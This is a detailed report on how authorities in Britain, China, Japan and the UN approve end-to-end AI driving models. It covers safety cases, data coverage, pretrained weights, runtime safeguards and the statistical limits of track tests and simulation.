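This definition of "legally" suits a machine-learned driver better than the UN's "shall comply with traffic rules" because it allows for a low rate of violations. However, the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk.

The law is stricter once the car is in use. A single infraction allows the transport secretary to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent, but doesn't require any action. An infraction is anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human were driving, assuming nothing could be proved about the human's state of mind. If a car runs a red light, investigators therefore don't have to establish whether its neural network had any equivalent of knowledge.

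### What "careful and competent" means

No vehicle can be authorised until a Statement of Safety Principles takes effect, which requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Under the Act, the principles must aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft in June 2026, in its consultation *Automated vehicles*, and chose "equal to". It argued that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that such a standard might add to the requirements of R185. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought equivalence was too low a standard. The government responded that careful and competent drivers are already better than average. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

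Most of the British draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather and driving predictably. To assess such behaviour, two government agencies have adapted the framework examiners use in human driving tests. In the Netherlands, RDW is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners, a more definite standard than any in the draft.

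A driving test works with any architecture, but an examiner learns less from it about a learned model than about a human. An examiner who sees a learner driver slow down for a child near the kerb can reasonably assume the driver understands the danger and will slow down for the next child too. A network may slow down at noon but not at dusk, so the examiner has to test it in many more scenes.

The British government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise, and the government expects early deployments to be too small to show whether a vehicle had met such a target. Wayve's current London trial supports that expectation. It is limited to 15 cars, which would cover about 820,000 km in a year if each drove 150 km a day. That is less than half the distance in the European data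 that RDW used for Tesla.

Under the tenth principle, any human driving data that an assessment relies on should represent comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This probably doesn't apply to training recordings, because the wording is about judging whether a vehicle is safe. If it did, developers of end-to-end models would have to filter out drivers who speed. The draft leaves explainability to other parts of the rules.

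### Who answers for the car

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The Act does not specify whether this is the carmaker or the software developer. The choice is difficult when the carmaker has bought the model from another company and may be unable to retrain it.

A person who sits at the controls while an authorised feature drives the car is not criminally liable for how it drives. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that other road users can claim compensation from the car's insurer under a 2018 Act. The government can fine the entity, make it compensate people, or order it to make similar infractions less likely. Such an order may be hard to enforce when a learned model drives the car, because the developer can fix the reported place without fixing others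 like it, as with Tesla's failures at the junction in Joppa.

The Act's strongest provisions concern safety information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, unless it took all reasonable precautions. It also commits an offence if it fails to supply safety information that a regulation or official notice required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consented to the offence are also liable.

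These penalties are especially relevant to end-to-end models, because so much of the evidence for them comes from the developer's own simulations and logs. But withholding information is an offence only if someone required that information, so officials who don't know which test results to ask for will benefit less from the law.

The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as ETSC wants for Europe. Its marketing rules would let the government reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and would ban advertising likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised car can safely drive itself. Calling a supervised system "Full Self-Driving" would be an obvious candidate for that ban. Most of the Act, including these offences, is not yet in force. The government plans to bring in the rest in late 2027.

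### Wayve's two routes into London

Wayve's cars in London must carry a licensed driver because Transport for London licensed them as private hire vehicles, the category for minicabs (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The driver must sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible even while the model drives. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The cars can go anywhere in London except the airports.

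The other route is a permit for automated passenger services, the only major part of the Act already in operation. The UK government opened its pilot scheme to applications on 22 May 2026 (*Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). Ordinary taxi, minicab and bus rules do not apply to a service with a permit. The operator can use the permit for trials with a safety driver or, if the vehicle meets further conditions, for a service without one.

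The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out what a driverless taxi service needs:

1. A vehicle special order, which exempts the car from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended.
2. A government listing of the car as capable of safely driving itself.
3. The passenger permit, for which the local taxi licensing authority must give consent. In London that is Transport for London, so it can block a service even if the government considers the car safe.

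The car also needs ordinary vehicle approval and registration. The department warns that designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under current rules.

For the special order, the Vehicle Certification Agency audits the company's processes, assesses its safety case and runs its own spot tests. It works from a draft of the UN regulation that became R185, so Britain is using the UN approach before the regulation takes effect. Applicants can propose another form of assessment if they explain why the listed one is unsuitable and how theirs is equivalent. This gives the agency considerable discretion and could help developers of end-to-end models, since some of the listed standards predate such systems.

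An operator must report certain occurrences, such as collisions and traffic infractions, and must give initial notice within 24 hours of learning of them. It must also notify the agency before making certain software changes. Remote staff may send guidance to the car but may not drive it.

By 4 September, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process, according to Popa. Waymo says it hopes to offer driverless rides in London through the pilot scheme. In May, Wayve spoke only of launching its supervised service this year.

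### China's two mandatory standards

China is outside the 1958 Agreement and writes its own vehicle standards. In July 2026 it issued one for driver assistance and another for automated driving. Both are final:

| | GB 47955-2026 | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Combined driver assistance, meaning systems that steer and control speed together | Automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, except automated parking |
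| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Main subjects | Functions, data recording, the manufacturer's safety assurance, interaction with the driver, user instructions and training | The driving task, interaction with users, user notices, safety assurance, remote assistance |

China's driver assistance standard covers systems found in about 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). It classifies the systems by what they do, not how they work. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists the three types as basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted. The standard also covers user training, which matters for a capable end-to-end system because its drivers are likely to trust it too much.

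China's automated driving standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. Its safety benchmark resembles the UN's. The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must be at least as safe as "a qualified and attentive human driver". The assessment methods, also similar to the UN's, include conformity tests and a review of the safety case, according to IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes a version from March. Under the June draft, new Level 3 and 4 vehicles that fail the standard will be ineligible for type approval and sale, according to the Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving, Effective 2027* (2026).

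China has been approving Level 3 cars before the standard takes effect. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) mentions conditional approvals for two models, which the industry ministry granted in December 2025. A Changan may drive itself in congestion at up to 50 km/h, and an Arcfox is limited to 80 km/h, each on specified roads. Ordinary software can enforce limits like these, whatever AI model drives the car.

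### What the Chinese rules mean for vision-language-action models

Carmakers such as XPENG can sell vision-language-action models under the same two standards as modular systems. XPENG's supervised cars come under the driver assistance standard. Its robotaxis use the same architecture but would need to meet the automated driving standard, which requires comparison with a human driver. Evidence from the supervised cars would not be enough for that comparison, because it includes the drivers' interventions.

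The June draft of China's automated driving standard did not require lidar for Level 4, despite rumours that it did (Ian, *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*). This matters to carmakers whose models drive mainly from camera images, because adding lidar may mean collecting new recordings and retraining the model.

Carmakers had six months to prepare for the driver assistance standard and have eleven months for the other standard. A late test failure will probably delay the maker of an end-to-end model longer than the maker of a modular system, because retraining the model may mean repeating tests the car had already passed.

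In April 2025, the industry ministry also told carmakers that their advertising must not exaggerate what their driver assistance systems can do. The term "VLA" is less misleading than "self-driving" because it names a type of model, but few buyers will know that it doesn't indicate who is responsible for the driving.

### Approval in Japan

Japan regulates Level 3 and 4 systems through its Road Transport Vehicle Act. An amendment defined "autonomous driving equipment" as a regulated part of the vehicle and set safety standards for it, according to City-Yuwa's *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025). A driverless Level 4 service also needs permission from the public safety commission of the prefecture where it will run.

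These examinations are highly specialised and tend to be lengthy, which City-Yuwa's *2025 Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles Japan Chapter* (2025) describes as a barrier to deployment. The transport ministry, the industry ministry and the police released joint measures in June 2024 to address this. The government is also considering giving the Japan Transport Safety Board a role in investigating crashes at Level 3 and above. It aims to decide by about March 2027 and then submit a bill if necessary, according to a summary of the plan by the company Timewell.

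Japan's government has enlisted Tier IV, a Japanese developer of driving software, in a project on "transparent and traceable" end-to-end driving models. The consortium will build an open dataset of real recordings and AI-generated data, and use it to create simulated traffic scenes for evaluating safety, according to Autonomous Vehicle International's *Japanese government enlists Tier IV to develop an open data set*. Shared scenes could let an authority compare models from different companies, which it can't easily do when each company uses its own simulations. The authority would need to withhold some scenes so that developers can't train on all of them. Japan has also made a proposal on end-to-end systems at the UN.

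For Level 2 systems, the natural route is UN R171, since Japan belongs to the 1958 Agreement. The next version of Nissan's driver assistance system, ProPILOT, will be an important case. It combines Wayve's driving model with Nissan's own perception technology, and the prototypes carry 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, according to CarSifu's *Nissan to launch next-gen ProPILOT with AI by 1Q28*. Nissan has demonstrated the prototypes in central Tokyo and plans to launch the first production model in Japan by the end of March 2028, and later in North America and other markets (GreenFleet's *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve* describes the agreement with Wayve).

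How Nissan designs the system will determine how difficult approval is. If Nissan wants the car to start manoeuvres in Tokyo while the driver's hands are off the wheel, it will face the same problem with R171 as Tesla. The perception technology could make approval easier if it can override Wayve's model when the two disagree about an obstacle, because an assessor can test that check separately. If it only supplies the model with more data, the assessor must still judge the output of the whole system.

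### Who must prove what

| System | Who must prove it | What they must prove | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless pilot in Britain | The applicant | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful driver's | The Vehicle Certification Agency; a taxi service also needs a permit and local consent | Before service, with reports afterwards |
| Authorised vehicle in Britain | The self-driving entity | That the car passes the self-driving test | The transport secretary | Before and throughout use, probably from late 2027 |
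| Driver assistance in China | The carmaker | Compliance with GB 47955 | The type-approval authority | From January 2027 |
| Level 3 or 4 in China | The carmaker | Compliance with GB 44721, including the human benchmark | The type-approval authority | From July 2027 |
| Level 2 in Japan | The carmaker | Compliance with the rules on driver assistance, such as R171 | The transport ministry | Before sale |
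| Level 3 or 4 in Japan | The manufacturer, and the operator of a driverless service | Compliance with the equipment standards; permission for driverless operation | The transport ministry and the prefecture | Before use |

The requirements for Wayve's model depend largely on whether a human supervises the driving. A licensed driver is responsible for what the model does during the supervised rides in London. In Japan, Nissan will have to show that its car meets the rules for driver assistance, and its customers will supervise the driving. Neither arrangement requires anyone to prove that the model alone drives as well as a careful human. Wayve or a partner would have to prove that to remove the driver in London, and XPENG will have to prove the same of its own model in China if it seeks type approval for a Level 3 or 4 car after July 2027.

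## What must a safety case for an end-to-end model argue?

R185 requires a manufacturer to submit a safety case before an authority approves its driverless car. A manufacturer using a modular system can argue component by component that the car is safe, but one using an end-to-end model has to argue from the car's behaviour, the model's training and the safeguards around the model. Several steps of that argument have weaker support.

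### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van whenever stopping is physically possible". The evidence might be 500 track runs without a collision. The argument is the reasoning that links those runs to the claim, for instance why the dummies, distances and lighting on the track represent real streets.

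A test report contains only the results of the runs. A checklist records that the manufacturer met certain requirements, such as testing in the rain. Both can be complete and accurate even if the manufacturer tested only at noon and the car is dangerous at dusk. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to defend its choice of test conditions, so an assessor can dispute the reasoning as well as the results.

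Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Its boxes hold goals (the claims), strategies (how a claim splits into smaller ones), contexts (the conditions under which a claim holds) and solutions (the evidence). *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tree for SimLingo, an academic vision-language-action model. The top goal is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, and a context box limits that goal to the CARLA driving simulator. Without that box, a reader could take simulator results as evidence about real streets.

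### UL 4600 and what companies publish

UL 4600, first published in April 2020, is an American standard for judging the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It contains no pass/fail driving tests. Phil Koopman, an engineer who helped write it, told Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product." The standard lists topics that a case should address, but according to the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, the lists are not exhaustive and meeting the requirements may not be enough for an acceptable case.

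UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The developer need not show the case to outsiders, and the assessor reports how far it conforms to the standard without revealing its contents.

Waymo has published more about its method than about its results. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe *Building a Credible Case for Safety* as "a methods paper, not a results paper". Waymo writes its case in tables instead of tree diagrams. For each acceptance criterion, its staff must argue that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it.

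*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists Waymo's twelve criteria for releasing new software. One compares the car's collision avoidance with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the hazard. Another compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human rate. A separate criterion for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists collects notable events from all the other criteria for a qualitative review. Waymo believes the risks cannot currently be combined into one number, so a safety board makes the final judgment. The board also decides how many miles the fleet may drive and in which cities.

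The paper gives no targets for the criteria, because Waymo thinks industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Aurora (2023), a developer of self-driving lorries, has published the top four levels of its framework and says the full version has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. Outsiders can therefore see what both companies assess, but can check few of the results.

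### The argument for a modular system

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in London at up to 50 km/h. The top-level claim of its safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in London. Part of the case must deal with a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead of a taxi.

Full braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres, which leaves 13 metres for everything that happens before the brakes take hold. The car covers that distance in a little over 0.9 seconds. The engineers can divide this time among the components and make a claim about each:

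1. Perception lists the pedestrian within 0.5 seconds, with a position error of at most 50 cm.
2. Prediction includes every path the pedestrian is reasonably likely to take.
3. Planning orders full braking whenever one of those paths requires it. Steps 2 and 3 together take at most 0.2 seconds.
4. The brakes reach 8 m/s² within a further 0.2 seconds.
5. The components work together as safely as their separate results suggest.

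If all five claims hold, the car stops just under half a metre short. Each team has a number to meet, and an assessor who doubts the total can look for the weakest component.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a component like the first one. SMIRK is an emergency braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. Its neural network must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. Runs of missed frames matter more than single ones, so in 99% of half-second sequences of five images, the network may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

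Borg and colleagues then used the requirements for the network to derive requirements for the data. The images had to show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, standing, walking or running at up to 15 km/h, from every angle and sometimes partly hidden. They used a matrix to record which data requirement supports which performance requirement.

SMIRK's safety case has 34 documents, although the system handles only a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A case for London would be far larger. Its perception claim would also rest on a trained network, so a modular design reduces the difficulty of arguing from data but does not eliminate it.

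### The same claim for an end-to-end model

Only the claim about the brakes carries over unchanged. The company can still measure the total delay before braking, but it can't assign parts of that delay to perception and planning. It needs to divide the top claim differently:

| Branch | Claim | Support that the modular case had and this one lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | The car responds safely in every foreseeable kind of encounter with a pedestrian | A written planning rule, which makes one result a guide to similar scenes |
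| Data coverage | The data cover London's streets, people and weather | Data requirements derived from one component's narrow task |
| Training process | The recordings, rewards and pretrained weights lead to safe driving | A specification of correct output for each training example |
| Runtime safeguards | Separate software stops dangerous commands | An object list, already tested, for that software to use |
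| Monitoring | The company finds and corrects risks that it missed | A log that shows which component failed |

The scenario branch is the most familiar, because the company can stage or simulate each encounter. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) divides this argument into known scenarios, where the company estimates and reduces the risk, and unknown ones, where it needs enough confidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. A company with a modular system can use its planning rule to argue about some unknown scenarios. If perception identifies a pedestrian correctly, the planner will brake whether the person is carrying an umbrella or a ladder. The maker of an end-to-end model has to show by experiment that what the pedestrian is carrying doesn't affect whether the vehicle brakes.

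A list of scenarios can easily omit the important ones, as SimLingo's safety case shows. Yu and colleagues organised it around nine things the car does, such as turning at a junction, overtaking and reversing. None of the nine is a pedestrian stepping out. Three months later, *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested SimLingo and another end-to-end model, LEAD, on 100 simulated scenes with roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians. SimLingo's driving score was 41, down from 85 on an established benchmark, and LEAD's was 40, down from 95. In some of the failures, the car braked late for pedestrians or didn't brake at all.

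Harder scenes may explain part of the drop, and Sahu and colleagues did not run a modular system for comparison. But the result is a clear reason not to treat a high benchmark score as evidence for the pedestrian claim. Most public evidence about end-to-end driving nevertheless consists of benchmark scores, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), and formal proofs about such models are much less developed.

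### Specifying behaviour learned from examples

A modular planner needs a rule for how fast to drive on streets lined with parked vans. With a 0.9-second delay before full braking, a car can stop within 15 metres from about 35 km/h, but within 5 metres only from about 15 km/h. If the engineers assumed that someone might step out 5 metres ahead from behind any van, the car would have to drive at about 15 km/h through much of London. They have to decide how much risk of hitting someone to accept, and an assessor can read their decision and dispute it.

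An end-to-end model learns how to drive from recordings and rewards. If the recorded drivers passed parked vans at 40 km/h, the model will probably do much the same, even if nobody at the company ever decided that 40 km/h was acceptable. It is also hard to check whether each recording is a good example. For SMIRK, the box drawn around a pedestrian in a training image must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary. An inspector can measure the box, but has no equivalent way to check whether a driver passed a van at the right speed.

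The company can partly fill this gap by writing a specification after training. It could measure how fast the model passes parked vans when the pavement is hidden, and argue that those speeds are low enough. It could also compare the model with a reference driver, as Waymo does in its collision avoidance tests. But those tests start from conflicts that other road users create, so they measure reactions better than caution.

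The most workable solution is probably to set explicit limits for the most dangerous situations and compare the model with human drivers in the rest. For example, the company might set a maximum speed past hidden pavements and a minimum distance from people at the kerb. An assessor could test both without understanding the network. The rest of the model's behaviour would have no specification beyond "at least as good as a careful driver", and the company should state this openly in the safety case.

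### Showing that the data cover London

The operational design domain for the taxi service might list types of street, hours, weather and traffic. Wayve and Warwick researchers have developed a method called OASISS for checking a dataset against such a list. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes its three steps. First, the assessor checks whether the data include every relevant condition, then whether each appears about as often as it will on the road. Finally, the developer may explain why a remaining gap is acceptable.

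In the university's example, a car that isn't designed for snow may still meet it in London, so the data should include snowy scenes. The method is useful because it makes the developer list the gaps in its data. But the announcement's claim that the method will determine whether a system is safe enough for the road is too strong, because a model can fail to learn to drive in snow even when its dataset contains plenty of it.

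The first two steps also conflict. Suppose it snows during 0.5% of driving, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle in one video clip in 10,000. A representative set of a million clips would contain about 100 such pedestrians, but probably no more than one in snow. To cover the combination properly, the developer has to add staged or simulated clips, which makes the set less representative of normal driving. Aviation researchers face the same problem. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds that no comprehensive published process yet meets the European aviation regulator's requirements for both coverage and representativeness. One sensible response is to keep two test sets, one with many rare combinations for finding failures and one with natural proportions for estimating how often failures happen.

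All this applies to a modular system's perception network too, but an end-to-end model adds the difficulty of knowing which conditions to list. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, point out that a description of the operating domain depends on human understanding of what varies. Engineers can reasonably guess which conditions affect a pedestrian detector, such as distance, posture, clothing and light, whereas a model that does the whole driving task may respond to anything in the image.

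End-to-end models often rely on statistical patterns in their training data instead of the facts that determine safety, according to *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026). For example, a model might learn to brake at crossings in response to the car in front instead of the pedestrian. A table of what the training data contain would not reveal this, because the data would include plenty of crossings and pedestrians. The company would discover the problem only by testing the same crossings with no car in front. Besides counting what the data contain, it therefore needs to test how the model responds to pedestrians without the cues that usually accompany them.

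### Relying on pretrained weights

AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, requires a final test on data that has not influenced training in any way. A company that builds on a pretrained model may struggle to show this, because its starting weights, the numbers learned in training, came from someone else's data. Borg and colleagues, who followed AMLAS in their safety case for SMIRK, did not have this problem with their images because they generated them all by script. They reserved certain simulated people for the final test, including the only child in the dataset, so the network could not pass by remembering figures from its training images.

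The London company can't give the same assurance if its model learned from images and videos that the company has never seen, because these may include public dashcam footage that it later uses as a test. The best remedy is to record new test scenes after the supplier has finalized the weights. The test is then independent, but the company still doesn't know what the model learned or which kinds of pedestrian were rare in the pretraining data.

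The company could ask the supplier for a summary of the training data, a list of known failures and a promise not to change the weights without notice. If the supplier refuses, or if the company downloaded the model from a public site, the company has to assume nothing about the quality of the weights and argue only from the finished car's behaviour. That argument is legitimate, but it makes the safety case depend almost entirely on the scenario branch. The argument is weakest for rare behaviour that no test triggers.

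Pretraining on language also creates hazards that need their own claims. Yu and colleagues consider a passenger who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it. They offer two reusable argument patterns, one for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it carries out safe ones. The London case would need both if passengers can talk to the driving model. But Yu and colleagues derive SimLingo's main goals from five functions, none of which concerns the model's training data.

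*UniSTPA* (2025) comes closer to filling that gap. It extends an established hazard analysis method beyond the finished system to data preparation, training and the model's internal layers. In a case study of assisted motorway driving, it traced hazards to data quality, network design and training goals. The London company can use the method to decide where to look for faults in its own training process, but not to analyse pretraining records it doesn't have.

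A runtime safeguard can reduce the dependence on pretrained weights. The guard in the *Herding* paper checks each driving command against traffic safety rules and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. But it works only with models that output information about the scene. If the London model outputs only a trajectory, the company needs separate software to find the pedestrian, and the safety case must again include the perception claim from the modular case.

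The safeguard should also not share the model's pretrained weights. Suppose the model and the safeguard each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the safeguard instead misses half of the pedestrians the model misses, both miss the same person once in 2,000 encounters. Two systems built on the same pretrained model may well share errors, so the company has to measure the overlap before it claims any benefit from having both.

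### Can anyone challenge the case?

Critics of safety cases argue that a company trying to show that its car is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has raised this concern, and she also objects that tree diagrams can encourage such confirmation bias. Favarò and colleagues (2023) cite her and accept that Waymo's tables may have the same fault. To counter it, Waymo added one column for the limitations of each argument and another for the alternatives its staff considered and why they rejected them.

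Counter-evidence in a safety case is most useful when it is specific. Borg and colleagues disclose that every child in SMIRK's simulator is a boy and every road worker is a man, so a reader can see a weakness in the claim that the system recognises all pedestrians. Waymo has published the column headings but not the entries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the recorded objections are serious.

Independent assessment is the other main reply to the charge of bias. At Waymo, certified safety experts write the case separately from the staff who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for the company. SMIRK's developers used a method that estimates how many problems reviewers have missed. Their reviewers worked alone, then compared findings. If one reviewer finds 12 problems in a document, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total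 is 20, of which the two have found 16. The estimate is too low if both tend to notice the same obvious problems, so it helps to have reviewers with different backgrounds.

Secrecy makes outside criticism harder and affects who decides what "unreasonable risk" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises an influential set of industry definitions because they seem to give developers too much say over which risks are acceptable. Keeping safety targets and the results against them confidential is hard to justify, because the public would need both to judge whether a risk is reasonable.

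Safety performance indicators test a safety case independently of how persuasive it is. The company attaches a measurement to a claim and uses it during service to check whether the claim still holds. For the London taxis, one indicator could be how often the car has to brake harder than 6 m/s² for a pedestrian. If the case predicts this once every 50,000 km and the fleet records it once every 5,000 km, part of the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

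A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of human driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.83. Neither result shows that these indicators would warn of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, where there may be no measurable danger until the last second.

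Approval authorities also need enough expertise to question the case, and few vehicle inspectors have experience judging training data. Official guidance is still developing. Another Commission paper from October lists testing the suitability of safety cases among subjects needing more work at the UN. In the United States, NHTSA is considering a chapter on safety cases in its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

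An authority can make up for some of this lack of expertise by asking for predictions. It could choose 50 pedestrian scenes within the London service's claimed limits and have the company state in advance when the car will begin to brake in each. An inspector would then run the scenes and time the braking with a stopwatch. If the car brakes a second later than predicted, the company has misunderstood its own model, even if the car stops in time.

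## How much can tests and driven kilometres prove?

Track tests can reveal that a model fails often, and driving millions of kilometres on the road can establish an upper bound on its crash rate. But deaths are so rare that neither is likely to show before approval that a model kills fewer people than human drivers do. Regulators therefore combine several kinds of evidence.

### The UN's multi-pillar method

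A subgroup of GRVA developed the method that R185 and GTR 26 now use. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from DGITM at the French transport ministry, lists the method's pillars as audit, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. After approval, the method also uses data from cars in service.

| Evidence | What it can show about a learned driver | What it leaves open |
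|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether the company kept and reported all its results | How the car drives |
| Simulation | Behaviour in many rare or dangerous scenes | Whether the car would do the same with real sensor data |
| Track tests | Real sensing, steering and braking in chosen scenes | Busy streets, and scenes nobody staged |
| Public-road tests | Behaviour in ordinary traffic | Emergencies too rare to occur during the test |
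| Field data | How often harm occurs across a fleet | How a later version, or one without a supervising driver, would perform |

Under R185, the assessor checks whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" is enough to support the safety case. Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes this and related clauses in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer has to explain the metrics and targets it used to judge coverage reasonable. Coverage can refer both to the scenes used as test inputs and to the abilities the car showed in them. This distinction is useful for a learned driver because a thousand scenes in which it never had to brake hard provide little evidence about its braking.

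The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, lists a minimum set of tests, including a pedestrian crossing the road at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. Another test requires the car to brake no harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. Without a test like that, a model that brakes for almost anything could pass the others. The regulation also prohibits approval based on simulation alone.

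The regulation requires the authority to conduct or witness "at least" the listed tests. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) read this more loosely in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. Under their guidance, the manufacturer carries out most of the tests, while the authority agrees the parameters and selects which tests to run or watch. The guidance isn't binding, but an authority that follows it will see only a sample of the tests. It should choose that sample itself, preferably late, so that the developer can't train for it.

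### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a model hits the dummy in 2% of its runs through one track scene. It will pass three runs in a row about 94% of the time, so a technical service that repeats each test three times will usually see nothing wrong. Even 100 runs will pass without a hit about 13% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the technical service needs 149 runs.

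Those numbers are for one scene under one set of conditions. The EU regulation requires pass/fail criteria that cover every safety-relevant combination of parameters. Five car speeds, five distances, four light levels, four kinds of clothing and three kinds of parked vehicle already make 1,200 combinations. At ten runs an hour, one run of each takes 120 hours. Running each 149 times would take about two years of non-stop testing, so track tests can only spot-check a learned model.

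Selective reporting can make a clean result even weaker evidence. If the developer of the 2% model runs five campaigns of 100 runs each, it has about an even chance of getting at least one campaign without a failure. The report on that campaign would be accurate, and only an audit of the test records would reveal the other four. Auditors should also ask whether the developer fixed its acceptance criteria before seeing the results.

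### Repeatability

In an October 2026 UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan listed reproducibility among the concerns about end-to-end systems. Existing EU law requires the test report to record the parameters so that someone else can repeat the set-up, but it does not require identical results.

An authority can find out why results vary between runs by recording the sensor data from one run and feeding them repeatedly into the same software. If the output is the same each time, the track conditions caused the differences, though the model may still be too sensitive to small changes in light. If the output changes, the software itself is not repeatable, for instance because the onboard computer processes images with slightly different timing.

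Testers also learn more from measuring margins than from counting passes. Suppose two models stop for the dummy in all ten runs, one an average of 1.5 metres short and the other 0.6 metres short, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the distances follow a bell curve, the first will hit the dummy about once in 740 runs and the second about once in nine. This calculation fails for a model that occasionally doesn't react to the pedestrian at all, because the stopping distances from ten successful runs don't show how often that happens.

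### Replayed recordings and closed-loop simulation

Only simulation makes hundreds of thousands of runs affordable. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) points out that simulation also removes the physical danger and can run faster than real time. What a simulation can show depends a good deal on its type.

The cheapest method is to feed the model recorded camera images and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. Engineers call this open-loop testing because the model's output has no effect on the images it receives next. If the model steers 20 cm too far left, the next image still comes from the human driver's position, so small errors never accumulate.

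A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 25 metres ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². If the brakes take hold after 0.8 seconds, the car stops almost two metres short. If they take hold after 1.1 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. In a replay, the extra 0.3 seconds appears as a position error of about four metres in one clip, which is too small to notice in an average over 10,000 clips.

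In a closed-loop simulation, the model's output moves the simulated car, and the simulator generates the view from the new position, so the model's mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Other road users also need to respond to the car. If they only repeat their recorded movements and the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, a vehicle that would have slowed in reality may hit it from behind, and the simulator then records a crash even though the model drove well.

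Testing an end-to-end model in simulation requires a more realistic simulator than testing a modular planner. The University of York's guidance on testing includes simulating the decision functions alone, using an abstract description of the scene, which a modular planner can take directly as input. An end-to-end model has no separate decision function to test, so the simulator must produce camera images realistic enough for the model to react as it would on the road.

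### When is a simulator credible?

UN News reports that virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" under the new UN rules. EU law already requires the manufacturer to state what its simulator is for, to show that it is valid for the scenes in question, and to compare its results with physical tests. R171, in the version on EUR-Lex, requires the same for driver assistance. Ciuffo and colleagues say the authority should approve the tools before the manufacturer uses them to verify the system.

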